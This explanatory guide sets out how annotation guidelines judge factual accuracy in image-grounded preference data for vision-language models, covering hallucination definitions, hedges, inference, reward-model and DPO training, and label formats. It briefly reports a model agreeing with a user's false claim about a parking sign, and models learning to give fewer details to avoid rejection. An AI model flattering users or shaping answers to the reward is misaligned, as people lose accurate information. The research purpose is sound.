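# Annotation guidelines for factual accuracy in image-grounded preference data

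## What annotators are asked to judge, and what the labels are for

A vision-language model is a program that takes a picture and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes text in reply. People use these models to describe photographs, answer questions about them and read the signs in them. Developers typically build one by joining two existing networks: a vision encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which produces text one fragment at a time. In LLaVA, an open model common in this research, a single linear layer converts the encoder's numbers into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its reply from the picture and prompt together, much as it would continue a longer piece of text.

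A response is usually fluent whether or not it is right. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) note in *Beyond Seeing* that a response may identify the main scene correctly and still invent an object, or give a real one the wrong property or position. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trace part of the problem to limited training data. LLaVA learned to converse about images from about 150,000 dialogues that a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions, without seeing the images. Some of the dialogues did not match what the images showed.

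Developers therefore add a later stage of training based on human judgement. Annotators look at a picture, read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The resulting records are called image-grounded preference data. A written guideline tells annotators what to judge and how to decide doubtful cases. Guidelines usually put factual accuracy first. In LLaVA-RLHF, an early project by Sun and colleagues, annotators considered helpfulness only when accuracy did not decide between the two responses. Factual accuracy here means how far a response's statements are true, judged against the image and any other evidence the guideline allows.

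### One record

Sun and colleagues write a record as five items: an image, a prompt, two responses and an index that marks the preferred one. The two responses form a preference pair, one preferred and the other rejected. They may come from one model answering the prompt twice with some randomness, or from different models. For *MM-RLHF* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues gathered answers from several leading models and had annotators rank them. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, which is how about 30,000 prompts could produce more than 120,000 comparisons.

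In an invented example, a picture shows a man in a white coat standing by a parked bicycle outside a shop. The sign reads "OPEN 7 DAYS", two apples lie in the bicycle's basket, and there is a dark patch on the pavement. The prompt is "Describe this picture."

Response A is: "The man is a doctor. He is standing beside a bicycle, outside a shop. The basket holds three apples, and the sign reads 'OPEN 7 DAYS'. The pavement is wet from rain. The street is possibly in Paris. The man's coat is white."

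Response B runs: "A man is standing beside a bicycle outside a shop."

Response A makes eight statements and Response B makes three. The picture supports all three of Response B's statements, which are that there is a man, that he is beside a bicycle and that he is outside a shop.

| Statement in response A | What the picture shows |
|---|---|
| The man is a doctor | A man in a white coat |
| He is beside a bicycle | A man standing by a parked bicycle |
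| They are outside a shop | A shop behind the man and the bicycle |
| The basket holds three apples | Two apples in the basket |
| The sign reads "OPEN 7 DAYS" | A sign with those words |
| The pavement is wet from rain | A dark patch on the pavement |
| The street is possibly in Paris | A street, and one sign, in English |
| The coat is white | A white coat |

### Claims, and three things a picture can do to them

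A claim is one statement in a response that a reader can judge true or false on its own. Dividing a response into claims takes some judgement. "The pavement is wet from rain" counts as one claim in the table, but an annotator could reasonably split it into two, that the pavement is wet and that rain is the cause, which would give response A nine claims.

Research on visual entailment, the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a picture, provides a clear vocabulary for judging claims. In *e-SNLI-VE*, Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020) gave annotators three options. A sentence is an entailment if the image holds enough evidence to conclude that it is true, a contradiction if the image holds enough evidence to conclude that it is false, and neutral otherwise. In preference data, the last two options correspond to the two kinds of faulty claim. A contradicted claim is one that the image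 shows to be false, such as the three apples. An unsupported claim is one that the image does not show to be either true or false, such as the claim that rain darkened the pavement, when a spilled bucket or a leaking van could also have done so.

Guidelines differ on how much evidence is "enough." The one that Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) used for *In the Eye of the Beholder* is stricter than Do and colleagues' guideline. It counts a sentence as an entailment only if the sentence is "definitely true" given the picture. The white coat does not show that the man is definitely a doctor, since pharmacists and butchers wear white coats too. Under Do and colleagues' looser wording, an annotator might still argue that the coat is enough evidence.

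Content that goes wrong in these ways is usually called hallucination, but the term's meaning varies between projects. The narrow sense covers only what the image contradicts, while the wider sense also includes what the image fails to support. A single project can use both. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) used the wider sense for their SHEEP dataset, in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages in answers about images. They selected some of those answers using a model judge, a vision-language model prompted to do the annotator's job. The judge's prompt opens by defining hallucinations as cases where the text "contradicts the image", but one of its later categories includes imagined actions that the image does not support. Response A contains one hallucination under the narrow definition, the apples, and may contain as many as four under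 the wider one.

The wider definition can also cover true claims. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which describes a system for detecting hallucinated passages, examined the SHEEP labels and found that annotators had marked correct inferences about where a photograph was taken as hallucinations because nothing in the picture explicitly showed the location. An annotator might fault the claim about the invented street even if the street were in Paris.

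An instruction to choose "the more accurate response" does not specify how annotators should compare these two. Response B makes three claims and no errors. Response A makes four claims that are plainly true, three that are doubtful, and one that is certainly wrong. B has a higher share of true claims, but A has more of them, and a reader could learn what the sign said only from A.

### What the label does in training

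The choice matters because of what happens to it next. In the older of two common methods, developers first train a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to give any response a score. It is often a copy of the vision-language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number where the original put out text. For each pair, training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

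loss = −log sigmoid( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here r(preferred) is the reward model's score for the response the annotator chose, and r(rejected) is its score for the other response. The model receives the image and the prompt along with each response. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The minus sign makes the loss a positive number, which shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. Training averages the loss over all the pairs in the dataset.

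The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The model assumes that every response has a hidden quality score, and that the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is the sigmoid of the first response's score minus the second's (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Minimising the loss means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

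If the reward model scores both responses equally, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the loss drops to about 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss rises to about 2.13. The slope of the loss is also steeper when the preferred response trails, with a magnitude of 0.88 at a deficit of 2 points and 0.12 at a lead of 2 points, so the pairs that the reward model and the annotator rank differently change the model most. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so when both responses are poor, the reward model learns which is less poor but not how poor they are.

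The vision-language model then writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the vision-language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. No annotator sees these new responses. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 human preferences and then ran reinforcement learning on about 72,000 prompts, so each human choice affected training well beyond the image it was about. In early trials, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the new responses, so they gave it captions and other written facts about the images.

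The newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces r with β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of that model from before this training assigns to it, and β is a constant that controls how far the two may diverge. Minimising the loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with no reinforcement learning.

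In their standard form, both methods collect the annotator's choice but not the reason for it. If the annotator picks response B, training will favour B over A, but the record does not show whether the annotator chose it because of the apples, the doctor or simply the length of the answer. Zhang and colleagues consider this a defect of ordinary reward models, and used annotators' explanations to train theirs to write a critique before giving a score.

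If annotators reject responses for every doubtful detail across thousands of pairs, a model can learn to lower its risk of rejection by giving fewer details, even when the labels don't record why each response was rejected. Alqahtani and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained versions of LLaVA on preference pairs about hallucination. On AMBER, a benchmark for image descriptions, the hallucination score fell from 35.9 to between 25.1 and 26.9, depending on the version. The score for how much of the picture the descriptions covered also fell, from 51.7 to between 49.6 and 50.4. The loss of coverage is small compared with the drop in hallucination, and Alqahtani and colleagues warn that aggregate scores like these cannot establish that one change caused the other.

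### Checking against a picture

When annotators check a summary against a document, they can find the sentence that settles a claim, quote it, and show it to a colleague who disagrees. With an image, they must first notice the relevant part, decide what it is, and put that into words before they can compare it with the claim. Two careful people can disagree at any of these steps, before they apply the guideline.

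A picture also contains more information than any description of it. The first visual entailment dataset used statements that annotators had labelled by comparing them with captions, and kept those labels when each caption was replaced with the photograph it described. Do and colleagues checked 150 of the statements labelled neutral and found that 30.6% of the labels were wrong for the photographs. For example, a caption might not mention whether a crowd was outdoors, while the photograph showed that it was.

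Annotators may agree no more when they judge a statement against a photograph than when they judge it against a caption. Riedler and colleagues had the same five people judge each of 225 statements twice, first against the caption and later against the photograph. All five agreed on 105 statements when they had the captions and on 92 when they had the photographs. Disagreement fell for 63 statements and rose for 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from chance. The team used only statements originally labeled neutral, because these are especially sensitive to the switch from caption to photograph, so the proportions will not carry over to everyday claims about a bicycle or a shop.

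In one of their cases, seeing the photograph divided the annotators. The caption read "A man, a gun, and a dog", and the statement was that a hunter is posing with his dog. With only the caption, all five annotators chose neutral. With the photograph, two stayed neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting, not posing, and one chose entailment because the man and dog were evidently out hunting. The three who changed their labels each judged the whole statement by one part of the scene.

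Annotators sometimes disagree because one has better eyesight or more patience than another. Do and colleagues describe a photograph with an American flag in the background that is very hard to see. An annotator who finds it will call a statement about the flag true, and one who misses it may call the same statement unsupported or even false. *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (2025) distinguishes this kind of disagreement from disagreement over wording. Two annotators who answered the same questions about objects in images gave the same answer 70% of the time, without correction for chance. Some of their disagreements came from the question, such as whether a knife with a metal blade and a wooden handle counts as a metal object, and a sentence in a guideline can settle that. Others came from uncertainty about what the image showed, which can't be resolved by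 changing the wording.

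## Deciding which statements about an image count as false

Response A contains one, three, or four factual errors, depending on whether the guideline counts an unsupported claim as an error and whether a hedge, a word such as "possibly" that marks uncertainty, excuses such a claim.

| Claim in response A | Only contradicted claims are errors | Unsupported claims are errors too, unless hedged | Hedged claims get no exemption |
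|---|---|---|---|
| The basket holds three apples | Error | Error | Error |
| The man is a doctor | | Error | Error |
| The pavement is wet from rain | | Error | Error |
| The street is possibly in Paris | | | Error |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The other four claims are true under all three rules, and response B has no errors under any of them, so an annotator who chose the response with fewer errors would always pick B. But suppose response A had the number of apples right. If only contradicted claims count as errors, neither response has any, and an annotator following the LLaVA-RLHF instruction would then choose the more helpful one. That could easily be A, since it reports the sign. If unsupported claims also count, A still has two or three errors and the annotator would choose B. The choice of rule could therefore reverse the pair's label in the training data.

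### Contradicted claims and unsupported ones

Under some guidelines, a statement counts as false mainly when it conflicts with the picture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, had annotators mark the faulty segments in a model's turns of a conversation. The annotators checked which objects were in the image and how many, what attributes they had, how they related to each other, and what any written text said. The claim about the apples fails the check on objects, but the claims about the doctor and the rain pass every check because nothing in the picture conflicts with them. However, the instruction also mentions content "irrelevant" to the image, so an annotator who disliked the rain claim could mark it on that basis.

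For objects, the line between contradicting the image and lacking support from it is hard to draw. *Hal-Eval* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines an object hallucination as the description of an object that does not exist in the image. If response A mentioned a dog by the shop door and no dog was visible, most annotators would mark it as an error at once. Strictly, the picture shows only part of the street, and a dog could be standing just outside the frame. The claim still counts as contradicted because readers expect a description of a picture to list what is in it. Readers don't take "wet from rain" to mean that the picture shows rain falling, so the absence of raindrops does not refute it. A guideline that limits errors to contradictions should state that naming an object that isn't visible is a contradiction, or a very literal annotator will accept the claim about the dog.

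Jiang and colleagues add a category for invented events, in which a model makes up an object and then a story around it. One of their examples is a kangaroo hopping near some zebras, apparently looking for food. If a model invented a dog outside a shop and said it was "waiting for its owner, who is buying bread", the dog would contradict the picture, but the owner and the bread would only be unsupported, since the picture doesn't show the inside of the shop.

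Researchers who work on text alone face the same choice. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) contains instructions for judging answers against a reference answer. Under these instructions, a detail missing from the reference does not count as contradicted, and correct extra details do not count as hallucinations. For images, the equivalent of a correct extra detail is a true claim that the image does not show. If the invented street really were in Paris, response A's claim would not count as false under this rule, provided that someone could confirm the location.

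One reason to count only contradictions as false is that annotators argue less about them. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a benchmark for models that judge other models' responses. During several pilot rounds of annotation, some annotators questioned details such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, when the image did not clearly show which. The team then told annotators to concentrate on major errors that were objectively wrong. The dark patch on the pavement is a similar case, and an annotator with that instruction would probably not mark the statement about rain as false.

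The drawback of counting only contradictions as false is that the model is not penalised for guesses the image doesn't contradict. Sun and colleagues argue that ordinary supervised training already teaches models to supply details they have not perceived, because whoever writes the example answers does not know how much of the image the model can make out. They hope that training on preferences will teach models to express uncertainty instead. Counting only contradictions does little towards that for jobs, causes and places, because a single photograph can seldom refute a guess about them. Guesses also matter to readers. Li and colleagues give the example of a visually impaired user who wants to find the restroom in a restaurant. Such a user cannot tell which parts of an answer came from the image.

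### What the annotator may use as evidence

Sun and colleagues told their crowdworkers that hallucinations are inaccuracies "unsupported by the image content or real-world knowledge". This could mean that a claim is acceptable if either the image or general knowledge supports it, or that it must agree with both. The first question on the annotation form asks which response has fewer hallucinations "in terms of the given image", which leaves out general knowledge. For their benchmark, MMHal-Bench, they used a text-only version of GPT-4 to grade responses, with a prompt that defines hallucination as information "not present or implied in the image or previous conversation". The project therefore used three definitions, which differ in what evidence can support a claim.

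Many responses mix description with general facts, so the choice between judging by the image alone and allowing general knowledge comes up often. One of the worked examples that Sun and colleagues gave crowdworkers shows a cat asleep on a couch and asks what benefits the sleeping place offers. One response explains that cats naturally like snug, warm spaces such as their mother's womb. No photograph of one cat could establish that, yet the explanation given to crowdworkers describes the response as "factual to the image". Annotators who judged strictly by the image would have to call the statement unsupported, while those who could use general knowledge would accept it or look for a mistake in what it says about cats.

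*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026), a study of vision-language models in several languages, has one of the stricter rules. Annotators mark an answer incorrect if the visual evidence is absent, contradictory or irrelevant, or if the answer needs outside knowledge that they cannot infer directly from the image. They still sometimes disagreed, mainly over subtle visual differences and fine points of culture. For example, one annotator may immediately recognise a regional dish or style of dress that another would have to look up.

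Yasunaga and colleagues have annotators look for visual, reasoning and knowledge errors, so a response can describe everything in the picture correctly and still fail because it gets a fact about the subject wrong.

A guideline that lets annotators use outside knowledge must also state whether they may search for it. When Mickus and colleagues asked people to write answers with deliberate mistakes for SHEEP, they required mistakes that an annotator could find from the image without a web search. In ordinary annotation, a ban on searching keeps the work quick and gives everyone roughly the same evidence, but it also changes the verdicts. Searching for the text of the sign in the invented picture, "OPEN 7 DAYS", would not help locate the shop. If the sign gave the shop's name, a search might find its address and show whether a previously unsupported claim about the city was true or false.

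### How strong an inference must be

Almost every description goes a little beyond what is visible. The annotator guideline for SHEEP addresses this by counting an answer as hallucinated if it is inaccurate or "more specific than it should be". Mickus and colleagues give examples of the second case. Annotators should mark a response that says a generic tropical beach is in Thailand, but not one that says a street is in Paris when the Eiffel Tower is in the background. If a response says a restaurant serves Mexican food, they should mark the word "Mexican" unless recognisable food or some other sign supports it.

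Annotators can accept even a claim about causes if the image supports it. They should accept that a man looks sad because he lost his job if his face and posture look sad and the picture also shows, for example, a termination notice and a box of packed office belongings. The image has no comparable evidence for Response A's claim about rain. Open umbrellas or drops on the shop window would make that claim much stronger. The claim about Paris is like the one about the beach in Thailand, because the street has no landmark.

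The examples in the grading prompt for MMHal-Bench are not quite consistent. In one, the image shows a panda on a branch, and the response mentions the panda's natural habitat. Sun and colleagues count this as free of hallucination, although the branch could be in a zoo. In another, the image shows a dog lying under an umbrella on a beach, and the response places the dog near the water. They count this as a hallucination because the image shows no water, yet inferring nearby water from a beach seems at least as safe as inferring the wild from a branch. A possible explanation is that "near the water" adds an object to the scene, as the dog at the shop door did, while "natural habitat" only interprets it. Someone learning the task from these examples would have to infer this distinction themselves.

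Sun and colleagues use a harder case to show what preference training achieved. The photo shows an airport, and the question is "Where is this photo taken?" The reference answer, based on the words "Welcome to Houston, Texas", is that this is an airport in Houston. The original LLaVA answered only that it was an airport, and a version with better supervised training answered that it was the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF, the version trained on preferences, placed the photo in a baggage claim area, "specifically in the lobby of the George Bush Intercontinental Airport", and added that the large sign indicates the airport's name and location. Sun and colleagues present this as the more helpful answer.

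"George Bush Intercontinental" is more specific than "an airport in Houston", but Houston has a second commercial airport, William P. Hobby, and the slogan fits both. If only contradictions count as false, the airport's name passes unless something else in the photo points to Hobby. The remark about the sign is more doubtful. If the sign carries only the slogan quoted in the reference answer, it doesn't name an airport, and the response has misreported it. Under the SHEEP guideline, annotators should mark "George Bush Intercontinental" even if it happens to be correct, because the reference answer supports only "an airport in Houston".

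In this case, a team can't predict whether a better-informed annotator will accept or reject the name. Someone who knows little about Houston may assume that it has one large airport and accept the name. Someone who knows that there are two will probably reject it. A regular traveller who recognises the baggage hall will also accept it, but with good reason.

The grading prompt pairs the same question and reference answer with a much more cautious response, which places the photo at the entrance of an airport terminal and adds that the specific location "cannot be determined from the image". Sun and colleagues do not count this as hallucination, since the response makes no false claim about the image's contents and a model may express uncertainty. But according to their reference answer, a reader can determine the city from the sign. A claim about what an image doesn't show can also be false,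 and a guideline should tell annotators whether to treat such a claim as a factual error or only as an unhelpful answer. Otherwise, a model that fails to read a sign can claim that the image doesn't show the location without being marked inaccurate.

### Hedges

The error count is three or four depending on whether "The street is possibly in Paris" counts as false, and SHEEP's documents can support either number. In the paper, Mickus and colleagues say annotators should not mark expressions of uncertainty, such as "it looks like", because it is desirable for a model to admit doubt. In the guideline, they tell annotators to leave the uncertain phrase unmarked but check whether the image supports the claim it qualifies.

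An annotator who had read only the paper would probably mark nothing in the sentence. One who followed the guideline would ignore "possibly", check "the street is in Paris", find no landmark, and mark "Paris". The two instructions are compatible if the paper's instruction applies only to the hedging words, but that reading fits poorly with the reason the paper gives. If hedging is desirable, it is odd to mark a hedged claim exactly as if it had no hedge.

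Other projects give hedges more credit. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), which covers text-only answers, treats a fabricated claim presented as fact as a hallucination. It treats a wrong answer given with hesitation or an admission of ignorance as an error but not a hallucination. This distinction helps in counting hallucinations, but an annotator choosing between two responses still needs to know how much weight to give such errors. *Tone Matters* (2026) tests models with questions about visual details that are missing or illegible. It counts a response as free of hallucination if the response points out that the detail is absent, declines to answer, or "expresses appropriate uncertainty". Sun and colleagues gave crowdworkers an example in which a response describes a busy street as "possibly Hong Kong". In their explanation, they fault the response for an umbrella that nobody is holding and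 do not mention Hong Kong.

A hedge can't reasonably excuse a claim that the image contradicts. "The basket possibly holds three apples" is still a mistake if the image clearly shows two. For claims that the image neither supports nor contradicts, always accepting a hedge and never accepting one both have bad effects. If a hedge always excuses these claims, a model can add that the man is possibly a dentist and the street is possibly in Oslo without being penalized. If a hedge never excuses them, "possibly in Oslo" and "in Oslo" get the same label, so training on the labels won't teach the model to prefer the more honest wording.

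Under a stricter rule, annotators would treat the hedge as part of the claim and judge whether the evidence justifies that degree of confidence. "Possibly" would then require some positive reason in the picture, and "probably" a stronger one. The word "appropriate" in *Tone Matters* seems to suggest this rule. Response A's hedge would fail, because the only visible clue to the location is a sign in English, which if anything counts slightly against Paris. The rule is fairer, but annotators have to weigh evidence for every "may" and "seems", and they will not all weigh it alike.

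### Counts, colours and sides

Some doubtful cases, such as those about quantities, are much easier, and a sentence in the guideline can settle them. Mickus and colleagues ask annotators to mark a wrong count of visible items, such as "three people" when only two are visible. Because the rule covers only visible items, annotators don't have to consider whether a third person might be hidden from view.

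Vague quantities need their own rule. In the prompt for SHEEP's model judge, Mickus and colleagues list "many people" as an error when the image shows two, but the human annotators' guideline has no such example. Two people are clearly not many, but annotators could differ over whether two apples are "a few" or five are "several". A workable instruction is to mark a vague quantity as false only when no ordinary speaker would use it for the number shown.

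The same approach suits colours. Describing a blue shirt as green is an error under the SHEEP guideline, but some people call certain shades blue and others call them green. A white coat in shadow may also look pale blue in a photograph, so the guideline has to specify whether annotators should judge the colour on the screen or the coat's actual colour, which is what most readers want to know.

"Left" and "right" can refer to the viewer's side or to that of a person in the picture. Mickus and colleagues count confusing right and left as an error in spatial relations, but they don't specify a viewpoint. If the man faces the camera and the bicycle is by his left hand, it appears on the right of the picture. One annotator could mark "the bicycle is on the left" correct and another could mark it false, even though both saw the scene accurately. The guideline can specify that left and right mean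 the viewer's left and right, except in phrases such as "his left hand".

Names of things cause similar trouble. In the Hong Kong example, Sun and colleagues fault the other response because the street has "an Apple shop but no Apple store". They presumably mean that the shop sells Apple products but does not belong to Apple. Many annotators would treat the two phrases as equivalent, and Sun and colleagues don't explain the difference in the example.

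### What a response may say about a person

The SHEEP guideline treats a person's job like any other inference. Annotators should mark "teacher" as false unless the image makes the job very clear, for example by showing the man in front of a classroom of students. By the same standard, a white coat outside a shop is not enough to support "doctor", though a stethoscope and a patient might be.

Yasunaga and colleagues adopt a firmer rule for wealth. Their benchmark includes 508 items from PAIRS, a set of images that Kathleen Fraser and Svetlana Kiritchenko created to study gender and racial bias in vision-language models. The items ask about attributes such as a person's occupation, social status or involvement in crime. A typical item shows a person and asks whether they are rich or poor. The preferred answer is "unclear", and the rejected answer is "rich" or "poor", on the grounds that appearance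 alone is not enough to tell.

In the original tests, which used models available in late 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the unbiased answer in 94.5% of these pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 76.8% and GPT-4o in 74.8%. The smaller Llama 3.2 model scored 20.9% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 20.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so these two models chose the unwarranted answer far more often than chance. High scores don't necessarily show that a model used the image, because "unclear" is always the preferred answer and a judge could score 100% by choosing it every time without looking at the picture.

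There are two reasons for the "unclear" rule. The first is that clothes and a face are weak evidence of how much money someone has. The second is that such guesses harm people even when they are more often right than wrong, and Yasunaga and colleagues put the PAIRS items under safety, apart from general correctness. The two reasons lead to different verdicts when the evidence is strong, as in a photograph of a man asleep on cardboard in a doorway. An annotator who had learned from SHEEP's example of the lost job might accept "he is poor" because the clues are visible, while one who had learned from the PAIRS items would be inclined to prefer "unclear". A guideline should state which reason applies, since annotators will otherwise supply their own.

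How a guideline treats statements about gender affects both invented responses. Mickus and colleagues list calling a man a woman as an error, which assumes that annotators can usually tell from the image. In one of Sun and colleagues' published examples, LLaVA-RLHF generates a refusal to state a motorcycle rider's gender and a warning against assumptions based on visual cues alone. If a guideline adopted that warning as a rule, the word "man" would be unsupported in both responses, giving response B its first error.

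### Questions that assume something false

Another problem with the answer about the motorcycle rider is that the image shows no rider. The question was "What is the gender of the person riding the motorcycle in the image?", and the reference answer is that nobody is riding it. The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and the version with better supervised training said a man. LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image showed only a parked motorcycle and did not give enough information to determine the rider's gender. Sun and colleagues present this as less hallucinated than the other two answers.

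This response is less wrong, but it still refers to "the rider". Whether that is an error depends on whether annotators judge a response's assumptions as well as its explicit claims. A strict annotator would mark the assumption that someone is riding as an error. A more lenient one would point out that the response mentions a parked motorcycle and expresses uncertainty. But that uncertainty is about the rider's gender, which more evidence could not settle because there is no rider.

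Li and colleagues deliberately used questions of this kind, and found that models were especially prone to hallucinate when they should have rejected the premise or declined to answer. One question asked for the colour of a cat sitting on a desk. There was no cat, but LLaVA-1.5 replied that it was black. In another, the questioner suggested that a sign banned parking from 7 am to 7 pm and asked the model to check. The sign read 8 am to 2 pm, but Qwen3-VL agreed with the questioner and added that it was right to double-check. Annotators marked the false details in both answers, although the questioner had introduced them. A guideline needs to make explicit that such details count as false, because some annotators will feel that a model should not lose marks for accepting what a user told it.

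A guideline can sensibly let a response adopt a premise from the prompt that the image leaves open, and expect it to correct one that the image contradicts. If the prompt for the invented picture were "What does the doctor have in his basket?", the picture would not show whether the man is a doctor, but the user may know him. "The doctor has two apples" would then be a reasonable answer, even under a guideline that marks "the man is a doctor" in response A. The definition in the MMHal-Bench prompt allows for this, since it accepts information from the previous conversation as well as the image.

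### Why a definition leaves some cases open

Most of these rules depend on a word such as "supported", "clearly" or "implied", and support comes in degrees. A short calculation shows why two careful people can apply the same word to the same coat and reach different verdicts. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, and evidence changes them as follows:

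odds(doctor, given the coat) = odds(doctor) × P(coat if a doctor) / P(coat if not a doctor)

The last part, the ratio of two probabilities, measures how strongly the coat suggests that the man is a doctor. Suppose, with invented figures, that two annotators both believe a white coat on the street is 20 times as common among doctors as among other men. The first thinks that 1% of the men on such a street are doctors, which gives odds of 1/99 × 20, or about 0.2, and a probability of 17%. The second lives next to a hospital and thinks of streets where 10% of the men are doctors, which gives odds of 1/9 × 20, or about 2.2, and a probability of 69%. If "supported" means more likely than not, the first annotator marks the claim as unsupported and the second accepts it, though neither has misread the picture or the guideline. They would also disagree over "he is probably a doctor", so a rule that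 judged hedges by their strength would not resolve the disagreement.

Raising the threshold to 95% would make both reject the claim about the doctor, but annotators would then disagree about other claims. An annotator who knows that Las Vegas has a half-size copy of the Eiffel Tower may hesitate over a tower in a blurred background that a colleague accepts at once. One of the visual entailment guidelines goes further and requires a claim to be "definitely true". Taken literally, this would exclude even response B's statement that the man is outside a shop, because the shop in the invented picture could be part of a film set. Annotators don't apply the standard that literally, so each has to decide how much doubt to allow.

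A project can record degrees of error rather than a yes or no. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* prompts a model judge to mark anything "not clearly supported" and to give each mark a strength, from about one third for a weak case to one for a blatant error. The SHEEP labels contain the same fractions, but they represent the share of three annotators who marked the text. A blatant error would therefore score only one third if two of the annotators miscounted the apples in an image and missed it. Turning either kind of score into a list of errors still requires choosing a cut-off.

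### Judging only what is visible

Telling annotators to ignore inference and judge only what they can see works well for apples, bicycles and coats, but it fails for pictures that people need knowledge to interpret.

Identifying a landmark takes knowledge beyond what is visible: an image may show an iron tower, but an annotator has to know that it is the Eiffel Tower. One question in Yasunaga and colleagues' benchmark asks for the name of the place shown and offers four US states, with Massachusetts as the correct answer. Unless the name is printed on the image, an annotator can confirm the answer only by knowing what Massachusetts looks like. Under a strict visible-only rule, the correct answer would count as an unsupported claim. Relaxing the rule for famous places again raises the question of how famous they have to be, and to whom.

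Most useful claims about a chart are not written in it. If one bar stands at 20 and the next at 40, "sales doubled" requires a calculation. The guideline therefore has to allow reasoning from what is visible and require annotators to check it. Yasunaga and colleagues asked experts to check the reasoning in responses to mathematical questions about images, including charts and geometry problems. They removed 40% of the samples that reached this check because a response with the correct final answer had flaws in the steps leading to it.

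A chart can also contain factual errors, such as an incorrect population for a city. A response that repeats the figure accurately agrees with the image but conflicts with the facts. It would pass under Li and colleagues' rule, which tests for conflict with the image, but might fail under an instruction that also lets annotators use real-world knowledge. To avoid this inconsistency, the guideline can have annotators judge such statements as reports of what the chart shows and mark knowledge errors only in claims that go beyond the chart.

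The visible-only rule is hardest to apply to medical images. Anyone can see a pale patch on a chest X-ray, but recognising it as a possible sign of pneumonia takes training. A crowdworker who followed the rule would have to mark a correct diagnosis as unsupported, and might prefer a response that only described the image as a black-and-white picture of a chest. A radiologist would call the diagnosis visible, or might ask for the patient's history before deciding. Yasunaga and colleagues recruited experts in each of the 30 college subjects their knowledge questions covered, in fields that included medicine.

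Whether something is "visible" therefore depends on who is looking, so a guideline that uses the word has to describe that person. This might be someone with ordinary general knowledge for street scenes and a trained reader for scans. Annotators who don't fit the description also need a way to say that they can't tell. Yasunaga and colleagues let annotators answer "I don't know" when asked whether a response contained major errors, and *Once Correct, Still Wrong* includes "Unsure" among the permitted labels. Without such an option, the crowdworker looking at the X-ray has to guess, and nobody using the data can distinguish that guess from a judgement.

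## Choosing what annotators mark: rankings, scores, spans or corrections

Once annotators have a rule for what counts as false, they still need a way to report their judgements. Suppose a project counts unsupported claims as errors unless they are hedged, and by this rule response A in the invented pair has three errors and response B has none. An annotator could choose B, give A a low accuracy score, highlight the three faulty claims, or rewrite them. Projects have used all four formats. The format determines what a model can learn from each label and whether anyone can later find out why two annotators disagreed.

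### Comparisons

LLaVA-RLHF used the simplest format. Sun and colleagues showed crowdworkers an image, a conversation about it and two versions of the last reply, both sampled from the researchers' own model. Annotators first judged which response had fewer hallucinations. If they called that a tie, they judged which was "more helpful or less incorrect".

Two responses can tie because neither contains an error or because both are equally wrong. The instruction to choose the more helpful response applies only when neither contains an error. When both are equally wrong, annotators have only the words "less incorrect" to guide them.

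Suppose response B had called the bicycle a motorcycle, and only contradicted claims counted as errors, so that each response had one error. One annotator might call question 1 a tie and choose A at question 2, because miscounting apples matters less than misidentifying a vehicle. Another might consider the motorcycle the greater hallucination and choose A at question 1. A third might call question 1 a tie and choose A at question 2 because it reports the sign. The training data would contain the same preference for A in all three cases.

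Sun and colleagues trained a single reward model for both accuracy and helpfulness, so a label affects it in the same way whether question 1 or question 2 decided it. They mention in a footnote that they were considering a separate reward model for honesty. A team that may want one later should store the answer to question 1 even when question 2 decides the label.

Comparisons can also make annotators look more consistent than they are. One annotator may reject response A only because it miscounts the apples, while another misses that error and rejects A for its claims about the doctor and the rain. Both choose B, so they appear to agree. If the next response counts the apples correctly but repeats the other claims, only the second annotator has a reason to reject it. Their labels will then differ, and the team will not know whether to revise the rule on inference or ask someone to look more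 carefully.

The format is still in use. Yasunaga and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, for example, gives one preferred and one rejected response for each prompt.

### Scores, ranks and reasons

For MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues asked annotators for much more. Annotators scored each response on five-level scales for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, and briefly explained their scoring. They then ranked all the responses and explained the ranking. Four responses required twelve scores, a ranking and several short notes.

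The faithfulness scale runs from "Severely Inaccurate" to "Highly Accurate" and describes each level. Response A, judged only on its apple count, could fit three of these descriptions. The lowest level covers references to objects that do not exist, and the response counts a third apple that is not in the image. The next level covers responses that are mostly correct but have some inaccurate details, and the middle level covers generally accurate responses with minor errors. Two annotators who noticed only the miscount could therefore choose ratings two levels apart.

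Response B has no errors but probably cannot reach the top level, because a "Highly Accurate" response must also include useful additional details. The faithfulness score therefore partly measures helpfulness, which has its own score. Several of the level descriptions also refer to a "true answer", which works for a question such as "How many apples are in the basket?" but not for a request to describe a picture, which has many true answers.

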